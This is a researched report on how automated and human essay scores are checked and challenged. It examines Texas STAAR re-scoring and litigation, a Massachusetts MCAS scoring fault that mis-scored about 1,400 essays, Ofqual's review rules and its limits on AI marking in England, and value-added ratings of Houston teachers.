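The agency told Alpine that the differences reflected the scoring scale and the difficulty of judging writing consistently, rather than automated scoring itself. That is a plausible explanation for most of the overall rates. It also supports Rinehart's other complaint, that the state treats the scores as exact when it rates schools. If two competent scorers often differ by a point, a school letter grade that depends on a few pupils' points is less certain than it appears, however good the engine is.

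Five districts had already sued Mike Morath, the state education commissioner, in August 2024 to stop that year's school ratings, and 28 more joined later. They argued, among other things, that unexplained exam results cast doubt on the automated scores. A trial court blocked the ratings. On 3 July 2025, the state's Fifteenth Court of Appeals lifted the block and dismissed the case in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025).

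School administrators testified that human re-scoring raised the scores on many of the tests they selected. The court answered that a re-score can show whether a machine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'"

The court's point is sound for a single essay, because the best engine in the French exam study did slightly better than individual raters. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its exams, similarly testified that machine scoring does better than a second human reading.

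The point is weaker for a large random sample. If human scorers gave higher scores much more often than lower ones, the engine would be too harsh by the state's own standard, which is human scoring. The districts couldn't show this with their re-scores because they had chosen the cases and the process hid any lower scores. The agency could fix the second problem by publishing how often re-scorers gave a lower score, without changing any pupil's score.

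The court asked whether Morath had gone beyond his legal powers, because otherwise he was immune from the suit. It did not decide whether the scores were accurate. State law did not specify whether people or machines should score the exam, and it left an independent body to judge whether the exam was valid and reliable. The court accepted that a committee of experts appointed by the commissioner was independent enough. Two committee members, including Ho, testified for the state. The districts called no testing experts, so the court held that they had no evidence that counted.

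The districts also had limited access to data that an expert could have used. One of the three judges would have let the case continue while they sought more evidence, including records of the state's re-score requests from 2021 to 2024. The majority thought the demands were too broad, because the agency would have to compile millions of other scores to put the results in context.

A narrower request, for the share of challenges that succeeded in 2023 and in 2024, might have been worthwhile. Only humans scored the redesigned exam in spring 2023, a year before the engine took over most of the work. Similar success rates in both years would have been evidence that human disagreement explained most of the score increases. A sharp rise in 2024 would have suggested that the engine was responsible, although districts that distrusted it may also have chosen different kinds of cases to challenge.

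### How Arlington's re-scores went missing

In 2025, Arlington's successful re-scores were not counted in its school ratings. The district submitted its 4,370 requests in June. In late July, the agency told the district that a problem on the state's side would keep the new scores out of the ratings, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal*. Smith told FOX 4 that the district had receipts showing it submitted on time, and that the error involved entering the re-score information on the state's platform (*Arlington ISD claims error with TEA caused lower-than-expected school ratings*).

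The ratings came out on 15 August without the new scores, and Arlington appealed. *Chapter 8—Appealing the Ratings*, the Texas Education Agency's rules for 2027, excludes late re-score requests from appeals, so proof of the submission date would matter in such a case. It also says that an appeal should rest on an error by the agency, a regional service centre or a testing contractor. An external panel reviews appeals, whereas the re-score has no outside review.

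In December the agency granted the appeal. In a letter quoted by Arlington ISD, it said that "multiple Arlington ISD campuses received inaccurate A-F ratings." Six schools rose by a letter grade, and the district's overall score went from 76 to 77. One of the six, Berry Elementary, moved from an F to a D. That change matters because five consecutive failing grades at one Texas school can lead to a state takeover of its district, according to The Texas Tribune.

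The appeal succeeded because the state had failed to carry corrected scores into the ratings, although Smith and some headlines blamed machine scoring for the low marks. The same failure could have happened just as easily if people had scored every essay. For nearly four months, parents who looked up Berry Elementary saw an F that the state later withdrew. A challenge process needs a good second scorer and a reliable way to update every decision that used the old score.

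### Automatic re-scores just below a cut score

Since December 2025 the state has re-scored some essays without waiting for a request. The trigger is a total score one point below the next performance level. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 8* (2025), known as House Bill 8, requires this kind of re-score under the new exam that replaces STAAR in the 2027–28 school year. A notice headed *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* (Texas Education Agency) announced the early start. ("ECR" stands for extended constructed response, the state's term for the essay.)

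A Texas Senate amendment made the automatic re-score free for districts. It also put into law that if a district requests a re-score and the score rises, the agency must pay for it. Districts can still challenge other scores.

This is clearly better for pupils than the paid process. It covers every district, including those that would never have asked for a re-score, and directs human scorers to cases where one point matters, but it has two limits.

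The state re-scores pupils just below the passing line but not those just above it. In the earlier hypothetical example, human scorers would raise the engine's score on 20% of essays and lower it on another 20%. If 1,000 pupils were one point short of passing, re-scoring would pass about 200 of them. If another 1,000 had exactly the passing score, re-scoring would fail about 200 of them, but the state doesn't re-score them. It would therefore report about 200 more passes even though nobody's writing had improved. There is a good case for accepting this, since a wrongful fail can delay a diploma, but it makes results from before and after December 2025 a little harder to compare.

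The rule also misses larger errors. A third-grader whose essay deserves four more points gets no automatic re-score if the total is three points below the next level. The Dallas results suggest that such cases exist, and someone would still have to notice the possible error and request a re-score.

Automatic re-scoring should also change which cases districts pay to challenge, because many of the pupils who were one point short in spring 2026 would already have had a free re-score. Arlington's success rate was nearly the same in 2025 and 2026, but that doesn't show that the engine performed equally well in both years.

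After the December 2025 exams, the Texas Education Agency gave each district a report with the original and updated essay scores for its automatically re-scored students. The agency described the report as a one-time document. A statewide version would be useful to outsiders because a fixed rule selected the essays, so districts didn't pick the promising ones.

### Who can afford to challenge

Arlington's 2025 challenge left 3,435 scores unchanged. At $50 each, that comes to $171,750, consistent with the more than $170,000 reported by CBS News. The district paid about $184 for each score that rose and $279 for each pupil who reached a higher performance level. By the same calculation, Dallas would have owed about $176,000. Alpine, a district of about 900 pupils, would have owed about $2,500 for its 79 requests.

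A large district can spread the cost of the fees over thousands of requests, but a parent challenging one child's essay score has, at the statewide rate, about a 70% chance of losing the $50. Ben Jones, the principal at Thomas Jefferson High School, where most pupils come from low-income families, thought parents there were unlikely to take that risk and was grateful that the district took it for them. House Bill 8 may not help parents who want to act alone, because its provision on requested re-scores mentions school districts and charter schools but not families.

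Many Texas districts had adopted deficit budgets, and a decision about re-scoring could affect their ratings, pupils' graduation and even teachers' pay, according to Cave (2025) in *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, written for a teachers' association. Texas has about 1,200 districts, but Dallas alone filed about a quarter of the 2025 re-scoring requests.

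Uneven use of re-scores affects district ratings as well as individual pupils. Because a re-score can only raise a score, a district that challenges thousands of scores can improve its ratings even if the engine treats every district alike. A neighbouring district with equally good writers may be rated lower because it could not spare the money or staff time. The fee also gives the agency a financial incentive to leave scores unchanged, since it collects $50 when its scorer does so and bears the cost when the score rises. There is no evidence that this influences the scorers, but an outside body could more easily show that it doesn't.

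Choosing which scores to challenge has become easier. The Texas Education Agency (2025) announced that, from spring 2026, districts could download written answers for a class, a school or the whole district. Staff can use these files to look for promising challenges. They could also draw a few hundred essays at random and have trained teachers score them without seeing the state's scores. The teachers' scores would be unofficial and couldn't change a pupil's result, but the sample would include essays that deserved a lower mark, and the district wouldn't owe the state $50 for each unchanged score.

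## Massachusetts: a yearly review window that exposed 1,400 wrong essay scores

In Massachusetts in 2025, doubts about three essays led to corrections in 145 school districts, whereas a successful challenge in Texas usually corrects one pupil's score. The exam was the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), which the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) runs through the testing company Cognia. Officials had been considering scoring the essays by machine since 2018 because it could deliver results sooner, according to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019).

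Every summer DESE sends schools early results and asks them to report mistakes before the scores become official. The people looking for mistakes work for neither DESE nor Cognia, but the form they use to report them has no place to challenge an essay score.

### From three essays to 1,400

Boston.com described the case in September 2025 in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. In mid-July, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit the pupils' essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, thought one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

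After DESE heard about the problem, Cognia investigated and had the affected essays re-scored. DESE said the problem affected roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays and was resolved in early August, well before the official results came out.

The two smaller differences prove little, because trained scorers often differ by a point or two. But ordinary disagreement is very unlikely to explain the six-point gap on the essay that originally received a zero. Crocker-Roberge knew the original score when re-scoring it, and another reader might have given it a four or a five. Six points is about 14% of the total on the third-grade English test.

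DESE also said that the fault affected the scores of one or two pupils per district, on average, across the 145 districts. Its other figures imply a higher average, since 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten each. Even if every affected pupil had two wrong essay scores, the average would be about five pupils. DESE may have meant that one or two was typical, with most of the errors in a few districts. If so, the clustering could help identify the cause.

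DESE called the cause a "technical issue" without explaining it. The *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (Cognia and Rhode Island Department of Education, 2026) contains some clues. Rhode Island uses the MCAS tests in grades 3 to 8, and scorers handle answers from both states in a single pool. Measurement Incorporated scored the essays with an engine called Project Essay Grade. If an essay was too long, contained unreadable characters or caused a system error, the software sent it to a person. If an essay reached the engine empty, it automatically received a "blank" code instead.

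So the software may have failed to recognise the fault, or lost the text and treated the essays as blank. The error could also have arisen outside the software, for example when Measurement Incorporated sent the scores to Cognia. The public description fits any of these. That year Cognia was moving the scoring work to Measurement Incorporated and schools were using a new exam website, so there was more reason than usual to look for technical faults.

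### What the discrepancy period covers

DESE first gives schools results for multiple-choice and similar questions, then a second version that includes the essays. The dates below come mainly from its *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) and *2026 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2026).

| Stage | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools first see essay scores | between 23 June and mid-July | 18 June |
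| Schools get preliminary results in all subjects | 6 August | 5 August |
| Schools can report discrepancies | 6–11 August | 5–10 August |
| Families see results | late September | 14 August (preliminary) |
| DESE publishes official results | late September | late September |

Along with the scores, schools receive about half of the essays in grades 3 to 8 and all of those in high school, according to DESE's *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (2025). Teachers can compare each of these essays with its score. For the remaining essays they see only the score, so an error is much harder to recognise.

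Only school and district staff can do this checking. In DESE's *Early Release Data Webinar* (2025), the reporting specialist Scott Kelley told schools not to share the early results with parents or school committees.

The formal reporting window lasts four working days in the middle of the summer holidays. According to DESE's *MCAS Early Release Data* (2026), the online form covers wrong student ID numbers, test accommodations, participation status and duplicate records. Schools report missing tests separately, as soon as they notice them. DESE then includes any corrections in the official September results. Under the 2025 rules, it would not review anything reported after 11 August.

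DESE credited the discrepancy period with revealing the fault, and Boston.com wrote that mid-July fell within it. But according to DESE's own schedule, the period opened about three weeks after the teacher raised concerns. The early release of essays and scores therefore deserves more of the credit. Lowell's report succeeded even though the form has no category for a doubtful essay score, an omission that might have led a more cautious district to conclude that DESE didn't want such reports.

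### How many essays a person reads

According to DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a machine and a person each score every grade 10 essay. In grades 3 to 8, the machine gives the first score, and people give 10% of the essays a second, "read-behind" score. A DESE spokesperson told Boston.com that the purpose of the read-behind scores was to compare the two scores for discrepancies.

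The account by Cognia and the Rhode Island Department of Education is less reassuring. They report that in grades 3 to 8, people scored the 10% of essays on which the engine was least confident, and the human score replaced the engine's. People also scored essays that the software had flagged for other reasons, such as copied text. According to a footnote, this design "yields no paired human–machine scores", so agreement between the engine and human scorers could not be calculated.

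Massachusetts may have arranged an extra check for its own pupils. If it didn't, most essays in these grades had no human reader, and the 10% that did could not show how accurate the other scores were. Texas also sends low-confidence essays to human readers, but it adds a separate random sample.

Teachers may not have known that an engine was involved. DESE's 2025 training slides still listed essays under "hand-scored items".

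### How averages hide a rare fault

If DESE's account is right, the fault affected 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%. If the 10% that people re-read is also a random sample, about 140 of those 75,000 essays would have a wrong score because of the fault. The sample would almost certainly contain plenty of evidence of the fault, but the usual summary figures would not reveal it.

Assume that the fault took three points off each affected essay, which is the average of the three differences in Lowell. The average score across all essays would then fall by

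3 × 1,400 ÷ 750,000 = 0.0056 points.

The table shows the effect on the agreement measures, assuming that scores have a standard deviation of two points and that the engine and the human scorers would otherwise have the same average, 60% exact agreement and a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.90.

| Measure | Without the fault | With the fault | Contractor's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized mean difference (SMD) | 0 | −0.003 | within 0.15 of zero |
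| Exact agreement | 60% | 59.9% | none given |
| QWK | 0.90 | 0.898 | at least 0.65 |

Even QWK barely changes. The fall in exact agreement is about a third of the margin of error for a sample of 75,000. The SMD would exceed its limit only if the same three-point fault affected 10% of all essays, or 75,000 instead of 1,400.

Crocker-Roberge told Boston.com that having people score 10% of essays might not be enough for such an important exam. Doubling that share would put about 280 of the affected essays in the sample, and more of them would be corrected if the human score counted. But the average would still move by 0.0056 points, so anyone watching only the summary figures would be no more likely to notice the errors.

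Testing the engine before the exam probably wouldn't have caught the fault either. Measurement Incorporated tested each model on about 300 essays from earlier trials, and all the models it used met the limits. Even if the fault already existed, it was so rare that a set of 300 essays had less than a 50% chance of including an affected one.

The follow-up in 2025 may have had the same weakness. Besides re-scoring the affected essays, reviewers rechecked the score distributions of randomly chosen batches. A batch of 1,000 essays would have contained about two affected ones, too few to change the distribution visibly. This check could rule out a much larger problem, but it couldn't confirm that Cognia had found every wrong score. Whether it had depends on how Cognia traced the 1,400, which DESE's statement did not explain.

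### Checks on single essays

A better check would flag every essay whose two scores are very far apart, regardless of the averages. Suppose that, without any fault, the engine and a person differ by four or more points on one essay in 1,000, or 75 essays in a sample of 75,000. Suppose also that a quarter of the 140 affected essays are off by that much, adding 35. The check would flag 110 essays, almost a third of them because of the fault. Someone who opened ten at random would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one essay affected by the fault.

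One clear scoring error can be enough to expose many, because the contractor can then look for others with the same cause. Cognia started with three essays in Lowell and found about 1,400 wrong scores across the state. Most of those might never have raised suspicion on their own.

This alarm needs people to score a random sample of essays. If they read only the essays the engine scored with low confidence, the alarm will miss any wrong scores it gave with high confidence. In grade 10, every essay gets two scores, so the alarm could cover all of them.

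The contractor could also look for implausible scores without paying for more human scoring. Software could compare each essay's score with its length and the pupil's other answers, then send the strangest combinations to a person. A long essay that scored zero, from a pupil who did well on the reading questions, would rank near the top. The most suspicious 0.5% would be 3,750 essays, a twentieth of the 10% sample. This check would probably miss essays that lost only one point, but it could expose the fault that caused those errors.

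In New Zealand, the educational research organisation NZCER (2026) reviewed the automated marking of a national writing test, identified six outliers and recommended investigating them. The country's qualifications authority did so, and has since added safeguards to detect problems with an essay's text so that the essay can be considered for human marking.

### What the teacher added

The Lowell teacher had information that neither the engine nor an outside scorer had. Someone who has read a pupil's work all year has a good idea of what that pupil can do, and will be surprised by a zero that doesn't fit. The company ClassCloud, which also covered the case in its newsletter, reported that the teacher taught third grade.

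Few teachers would have had a chance to discover the errors. If the wrong scores were spread evenly and each class had 25 pupils with one essay each, only about 1 in 22 third-grade classes would have had a wrong score. Schools could read only about half of the essays in those grades.

Across a whole state, though, the odds are much better. At least about 700 of the affected essays should have been visible to schools. Even if staff noticed and reported only one in 100, the chance of at least one report would be above 99.9%. Schools are therefore likely to catch gross errors, provided they can see the essays and somebody takes the first report seriously. But as with other challenges, they will rarely report scores that are too high.

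Finding the errors also depended on people passing the problem on. The teacher looked at the results in July, the district's leaders re-read the essays, and DESE had Cognia search beyond Lowell. If DESE had only corrected the three reported scores, the other pupils would have kept their wrong ones.

### The 2026 exams

DESE does not seem to have announced any change to the machine scoring of essays, or to the checks on it, after the error. No such change appears in the headings of its *Student Assessment Updates* from November 2025 to November 2026. The June 2026 training slides list the same kinds of discrepancy as before, and a doubtful essay score is still not among them. DESE does run a score-appeals window for its alternate assessment, which some pupils with disabilities take instead of the standard tests. In 2026 the window ran from 8 to 18 June.

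Two timetable changes affect who can spot a mistake. Schools had English essay scores by 18 June, earlier than in 2025 and before many teachers had left for the summer. Families could also see preliminary results on a new website, the MCAS Family Portal, from 14 August, about six weeks before the official release. But the reporting window had closed four days earlier, so a parent who spotted an error on the portal was too late to have the school report it for correction in the official results.

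## England: an exam regulator's rules for reviewing marks

The Massachusetts reporting form has no category for a doubtful essay score. In England, schools dispute hundreds of thousands of exam marks every summer, and written rules govern when a mark may change. Human examiners mark these exams, so the outcomes don't show how accurate scoring engines are. But the rules cover what to do when a second reader would simply have given a different mark, a problem that will also arise in any review of an automated score.

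The main exams are GCSEs, which most pupils take at about 16, and A levels, which many take at 18. Four exam boards set and mark them, and the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation (Ofqual) regulates the boards. In summer 2025, according to Ofqual, more than 1.3 million students produced over 17 million scripts, each containing one student's answers to one paper. Marking them took about 73,000 examiner contracts.

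### From review to appeal

Students who think a grade is wrong normally have to persuade their school to act, because the boards don't take requests from them directly. The exception is private candidates, who enter without a school. JCQ's *Post-Results Services, Summer 2026* (2026), a guide from the boards' joint council, gives the order of events:

1. The school asks the board to review a paper. It can choose a cheap clerical re-check, for slips such as an answer that nobody marked, or a full review of the marking.
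2. If the school still believes there is an error, it can appeal to the same board.
3. After that, the school can go to Ofqual's exam procedures review service. Ofqual's *What to do if you think there is a mistake* reserves this service for cases in which the school thinks the board did not carry out the review or appeal properly.

Schools can use this route after every summer's exams if they meet the deadlines, but outside checks mostly cover procedure. The exam board chooses and pays the reviewer, and also hears any appeal. Ofqual writes the rules and can punish a board that breaks them. Ofqual's *Notice of Intention to impose a Monetary Penalty*, for example, concerned reviews that Pearson, one of the boards, carried out from 2016 to 2019.

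The rules also try to keep individual reviewers impartial. Under Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance*, nobody may conduct a review if they have a personal interest in its outcome, such as pay that depends on how many errors they find. The board, like the Texas agency, still keeps more in fees when reviewers find fewer errors.

### Testing examiners with pre-marked answers

The boards try to catch bad marking before results come out. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes seeding, the method most of them use for on-screen marking. Before marking starts, senior examiners pick some real student answers and agree on a mark for each. The board then mixes these "seeds" at random into the answers examiners mark, without identifying them. Examiners whose marks are far from the agreed ones may have to stop, retrain and pass a check before they continue. The board may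 also review and correct their earlier marking. Examiners who mark on paper send samples of their marking to a more senior colleague instead.

A difference between an examiner's mark and a seed's mark is better evidence of error than a difference between two ordinary scorers, because senior examiners agreed on the seed's mark beforehand. But answers that senior examiners can agree on may be easier to mark than most.

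Seeding results also don't measure the quality of the marks students finally receive, because boards remove the worst markers and have their work marked again before results day. Ofqual (2014) reported that boards had given fewer than 2% of examiners the lowest monitoring grade, but cautioned that this measured the quality of the markers rather than the quality of the marking.

Seeding could also test a scoring engine, and it would detect small biases better than it does with examiners, because one engine marks everybody's work and all the seeds test the same marker. Suppose that marks on an essay out of 20 differ from the agreed mark with a standard deviation of 2. If an examiner marks 20 seeds, the average error has a margin of about 0.9 marks either way, so the board couldn't tell half a mark of harshness from chance. If an engine marks 400 seeds, the margin shrinks to about 0.2 marks,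 and the board could detect the same harshness.

Some details would have to change for an engine. The seeds must stay out of its training data. Some should be deliberately awkward, such as very long answers or ones with unusual characters, since a random selection may contain few of these. Seeds should also enter the system where real scripts do. The Massachusetts fault may have arisen while files were passing between contractors, and a test of the engine alone would have missed that. A failed seed test would put every script in doubt, rather than just one examiner's, so a board would need enough human examiners on call to re-mark at short notice.

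### When a reviewer may change a mark

Before 2016, a difference of academic opinion between two examiners could be enough to change a mark, as Ofqual showed in a graphic of its proposed reforms. Ofqual's guidance now allows a change only where there was a "Marking Error", meaning a mark that nobody could reasonably have awarded given the student's answer, the mark scheme and the board's procedures. The reviewer goes through each question in order:

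1. Correct any administrative error, such as a page that nobody marked.
2. If the question has only right and wrong marks, check whether the student got the right one.
3. If the question calls for judgement, correct any mistake that did not involve judgement. Then ask whether the examiner's judgement was unreasonable, and re-mark only as far as necessary to remove the effect.
4. Otherwise leave the mark alone.

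Unreasonable judgement includes marking that is much stricter or more lenient than a trained examiner's should be, and marking that seems to have no rationale.

#### An essay with two defensible marks

Trained examiners can give the same answer quite different marks. In one example in Ofqual's *Summer Series Symposium* slides, examiners gave an answer between 5 and 10 marks, and most gave it 7, 8 or 9.

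In an invented example, a student writes a history essay, marked out of 12, on whether railways or factories did more to change English towns. The mark scheme gives 4–6 marks for relevant points with little explanation, 7–9 for clear explanation supported by evidence, and 10–12 for a sustained comparison that leads to a judgement. The student explains both causes well but compares them only in a long final paragraph. Two examiners read the essay properly and follow the scheme, but give different marks. One thinks a single paragraph isn't a sustained comparison and gives 8, while the other thinks it draws the whole essay together and gives 10.

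| Original mark | What the reviewer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The reviewer would have given 10 | Stays at 8 |
| 10 | The reviewer would have given 8 | Stays at 10 |
| 8 | The examiner missed the final paragraph, which was on an extra sheet | The reviewer marks the missing part |
| 4 | The essay plainly contains clear, supported explanation | The mark was unreasonably low, so the reviewer raises it |

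The last row is open to some argument, because re-marking only "to the extent necessary" could mean raising the mark to 7, the lowest that fits the scheme, or to the 8 or 10 the reviewer thinks the essay deserves.

Ofqual defends the rule as fair to students who don't ask for a review, and it does not want a review to be "a second go at getting a better mark". Suppose 1,000 students wrote equally good essays and all received 8 marks. If 100 requested a review and half the reviewers preferred 10, 50 students would gain two marks and the 900 who hadn't asked would gain nothing.

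This is a good argument against replacing one reasonable mark with another on request, but it's little comfort to a student who needed a 9 and missed a grade because of which examiner read the essay. The review confirms that result. To reduce this kind of luck, a board would have to act before results day, by having a second examiner read the work of everyone just above or below a grade boundary.

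The rule also makes an English review quite different from a blind re-score. Reviewers must start from the challenged mark and may not consider whether the school's preferred mark would be better. Seeing the challenged mark probably makes them more likely to accept it, though the rule is meant to produce some deference anyway.

Two other duties would be valuable in any system of automated scoring. Boards must give reasons that address the school's concerns and, where appropriate, refer to the mark scheme. If a review uncovers a failure that may have affected other students, the board must take all reasonable steps to find out whether it did. Massachusetts checked for this after the Lowell complaint.

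### Fees and the risk of a lower mark

In England marks can fall after a challenge, unlike in Texas, which never lowers a score. The exam board AQA warns schools that "a grade can go down as well as up". The exception is coursework that teachers mark and boards check by sampling, a process called moderation. For now, a review of moderation can't lower a student's result.

The fees below, in pounds, come from lists that schools published for summer 2026: *GCSE Post Results Services Information Summer 2026*, *A Level Post Results Services Information Summer 2026* and, for appeals, *Post-Results Services*.

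| Service | AQA | OCR | Pearson | WJEC/Eduqas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE review, per paper | 44.85 | 67.75 | 50.00 | 45.00 |
| A level review, per paper | 51.95 | 67.75 | 57.00 | 51.00 |
| A level priority review, per paper | 61.70 | 83.50 | 68.00 | 60.00 |
| Preliminary appeal | 133.20 | 207.00 | 150.00 | 130.00 |
| Appeal hearing | 228.20 | 295.50 | 200.00 | 218.00 |

The priority service is for students whose university place depends on the outcome. Pearson waives its review fee if it finds an error that changes the grade. This condition is stricter than the Texan one, where any increase in the score is enough, because a student in England can gain several marks and stay on the same grade. Most grades depend on more than one paper, so having every paper reviewed can cost two or three times the amount in the table.

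### The 2025 figures

The latest figures are in Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). (The AS level is a shorter qualification than the A level.)

| Summer 2025 | GCSE | AS and A level |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews requested | 389,730 | 103,175 |
| Grades awarded | 5,661,970 | 864,810 |
| Grades challenged | 243,150 (4.3%) | 58,830 (6.8%) |
| Grades changed | 58,725 (1.0%) | 14,150 (1.6%) |
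| Share of challenged grades that changed | 24.2% | 24.1% |

If every board charged £50 for a GCSE review and used Pearson's refund rule, schools would have paid roughly £260 in fees for each grade that changed.

Reviews rarely lowered a grade, though they lowered marks quite often. Of the GCSE marks that boards reviewed, about 26% rose and 11% fell. About 58,500 GCSE grades went up and only about 230 went down, or roughly one in every thousand challenged. The most likely explanation is that schools mostly challenge results just below a boundary. The grade they challenged most was a 3, one short of the 4 that students need for many courses and jobs. If a grade 3 covers totals from 60 to 79, a student with 78 needs two more marks for a 4 but would have to lose 19 to drop to a 2, so the risk of a lower grade is very small.

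Marks can fall as well as rise on review, so Ofqual can publish both, whereas the Texas districts never saw falls. But schools, like the Texas districts, choose which marks to challenge, so the figures can't show what share of all marks are wrong. *How many exam grades contain marking errors?*, an article in the education magazine Tes, makes this complaint. In 2025 reviewers changed 38.8% of the marks they looked at, or about 1.1% of all marks awarded. Boards could estimate the true share by reviewing a random sample of unchallenged scripts in the same way.

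A sample of that kind might also settle whether reviewers apply the rule evenly. On AQA's first GCSE English language paper, 17% of 42,700 reviews changed the mark. On the two OCR English language papers in Ofqual's list of the most-reviewed papers, the figures were 28% and 30%. AQA's examiners may have made fewer errors, or its reviewers may have been readier to call a doubtful mark reasonable, and the published totals are consistent with either explanation.

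### The calculated grades of 2020

There were no reviews of marking in 2020 or 2021 because the pandemic had forced exams to be cancelled, according to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2024). In 2020 Ofqual tried to replace the exams with a statistical model. Schools sent in the grade they expected each student to get, and ranked their students in each subject. For larger classes, the model took the school's results in that subject from recent years, adjusted them for how well the current students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting set of grades in rank order, without using the expected grades.

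So if the model predicted two A* grades and four As for a chemistry class of 20, the student ranked seventh could not get higher than a B, however good that student was. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to help private schools.

When A level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades in England were lower than the teachers' grades. Ofqual had designed the model to keep the national distribution close to that of earlier years, and it did. Students could not ask for a re-score, because there were no scripts. Schools could appeal if the board had used the wrong data, or if their past results were a poor guide to an unusual year group. Students could not contest the rank their teachers gave them, but they could complain to the school about bias or malpractice. Two days before results, ministers promised that a good mock exam result would also be grounds for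 appeal. Ofqual published the terms for these appeals on 15 August and suspended them within hours.

On 17 August, after protests and a similar reversal in Scotland, Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades. Students received their teachers' grade, or the calculated one if it was higher. The model had kept standards steady on average, but when it lowered a student's grade, neither Ofqual nor the schools could give a reason based on that student's own work.

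### AI as sole marker or as a check

Ofqual told awarding organisations in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. In a policy paper the following April, Ofqual (2024) explained that the rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that AI marking might be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain. It accepted that AI could complement human marking and check its quality. Ofqual does not count a computer as AI if it marks by a fixed scheme set by human experts, so something like the Texas rules for short typed answers would probably fall outside the ban.

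Ofqual updated the policy paper in July 2026 and presents the new version as a plan to enable safe innovation and keep regulation proportionate. In its notice *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, BATOD, an association of teachers of the deaf, describes the regulatory approach as unchanged.

Williamson (2026) sets out the principles behind this position more fully in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the regulator. Williamson accepts that there are good arguments for AI marking under the right conditions, but finds that the evidence so far does not establish a general case for it in high-stakes exams. Each exam would need evidence covering its own questions and students. Agreement with human marks would not be enough, and the evidence would need to be much stronger for AI that marks alone than for AI that only checks human marking.

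Williamson also warns that having a human in the process guarantees little, because someone who approves the machine's marks without scrutiny has left the decision to the machine. People may also be worse at checking marks than at marking, particularly when most of the marks they check are correct.

The industry is more impatient. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, points out that human examiners get tired, drift and disagree, and cites a project in which AI marks agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses. The point about human examiners is fair, but the 91% figure is hard to judge without knowing how long the answers were, how many marks were available and what counted as agreement.

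#### What this means for reviews

The ban on AI as the sole marker also covers reviews, so an exam board can't let AI alone decide a challenge to a mark. This follows from Ofqual's definition of an assessor, quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, as a person who marks or reviews marking.

Using AI as a check would require almost no change to the review rules. A board could run an engine over every script before results day and send those with the largest gaps between the engine's mark and the examiner's to a second examiner, who would see neither mark. This would help students whose schools never pay for reviews. If a student later learned that the engine gave a higher mark, this would do little to support a challenge, because evidence for another mark does not make the examiner's judgement unreasonable.

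Ofqual would need to rewrite its rules if it ever allowed AI as the primary marker. Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator, believes that students should be able to ask why they got a mark, and has warned that appeals would become "complex and difficult", according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). Part of the present test would still work, since a reviewer can judge whether a mark is reasonable for a given answer whoever or whatever awarded it. Judging whether the marker had a rationale would be harder, even with a more accurate engine, because, as Williamson notes, the reasoning steps that an AI system reports need not be the ones that produced its answer.

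Deference to the original mark would be even harder to defend after machine marking, because it assumes that a trained person has already made a reasonable judgement, and no person would have. But if every challenge led to a new human mark, students whose schools paid would again get the second chance that Ofqual wants to prevent. One of the designs Williamson lists, in which people mark all or some of the scripts a second time, could avoid this. If everyone near a grade boundary had that second mark before results day, the later review could go back to looking for errors. The board would lose much of the saving that made the engine attractive, and it would have to keep enough trained examiners to do the work.

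## Houston and New York State: teachers who took their scores to court

In 2014, teachers in Houston and on Long Island went to court over their "value-added" scores, which software calculates from thousands of pupils' test results. Checking such a score means repeating the calculation, whereas a reviewer who doubts an exam mark in England can read the student's script. The judges were independent of the school authorities, but they looked at the scores only because teachers sued, and neither judge recomputed one.

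### Comparing a class with a prediction

A value-added score estimates a teacher's effect on pupils' test results. Software uses the pupils' earlier results to predict how they would do with an average teacher, then compares the prediction with their actual results. Houston used EVAAS, a system made by the software company SAS.

Suppose a class should average 70 on this year's maths test, judging by its earlier results, but averages 66. The teacher's estimated effect is −4 points. Some of that gap may be luck, so EVAAS also calculates a standard error, a measure of uncertainty that tends to be larger for small classes. If the standard error is 1.9, then

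index = −4 ÷ 1.9 = −2.1

Houston rated teachers "well below" expected growth if their index was less than −2, and "below" if it was at least −2 but less than −1. An index from −1 up to 1 meant no detectable difference from average, and the two higher ratings started at 1 and 2. The real calculation has more steps. *Understanding Value-Added Analysis* (Houston Independent School District, 2012) explains, for instance, that EVAAS assumes a teacher is average until the evidence shows otherwise, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

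### Dismissals in Houston

Student performance counted for half of a Houston teacher's evaluation from 2012 to 2014 and 30% the following year, according to the 2017 opinion in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas. The school district measured student performance with EVAAS where possible.

In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of its ineffective teachers, whom the school board's monitoring system defined as those with an EVAAS index of −2 or lower. Principals' evaluations depended partly on whether the district met this goal. Only 20% to 25% of these teachers left each year between 2011 and 2014, so the district fell far short.

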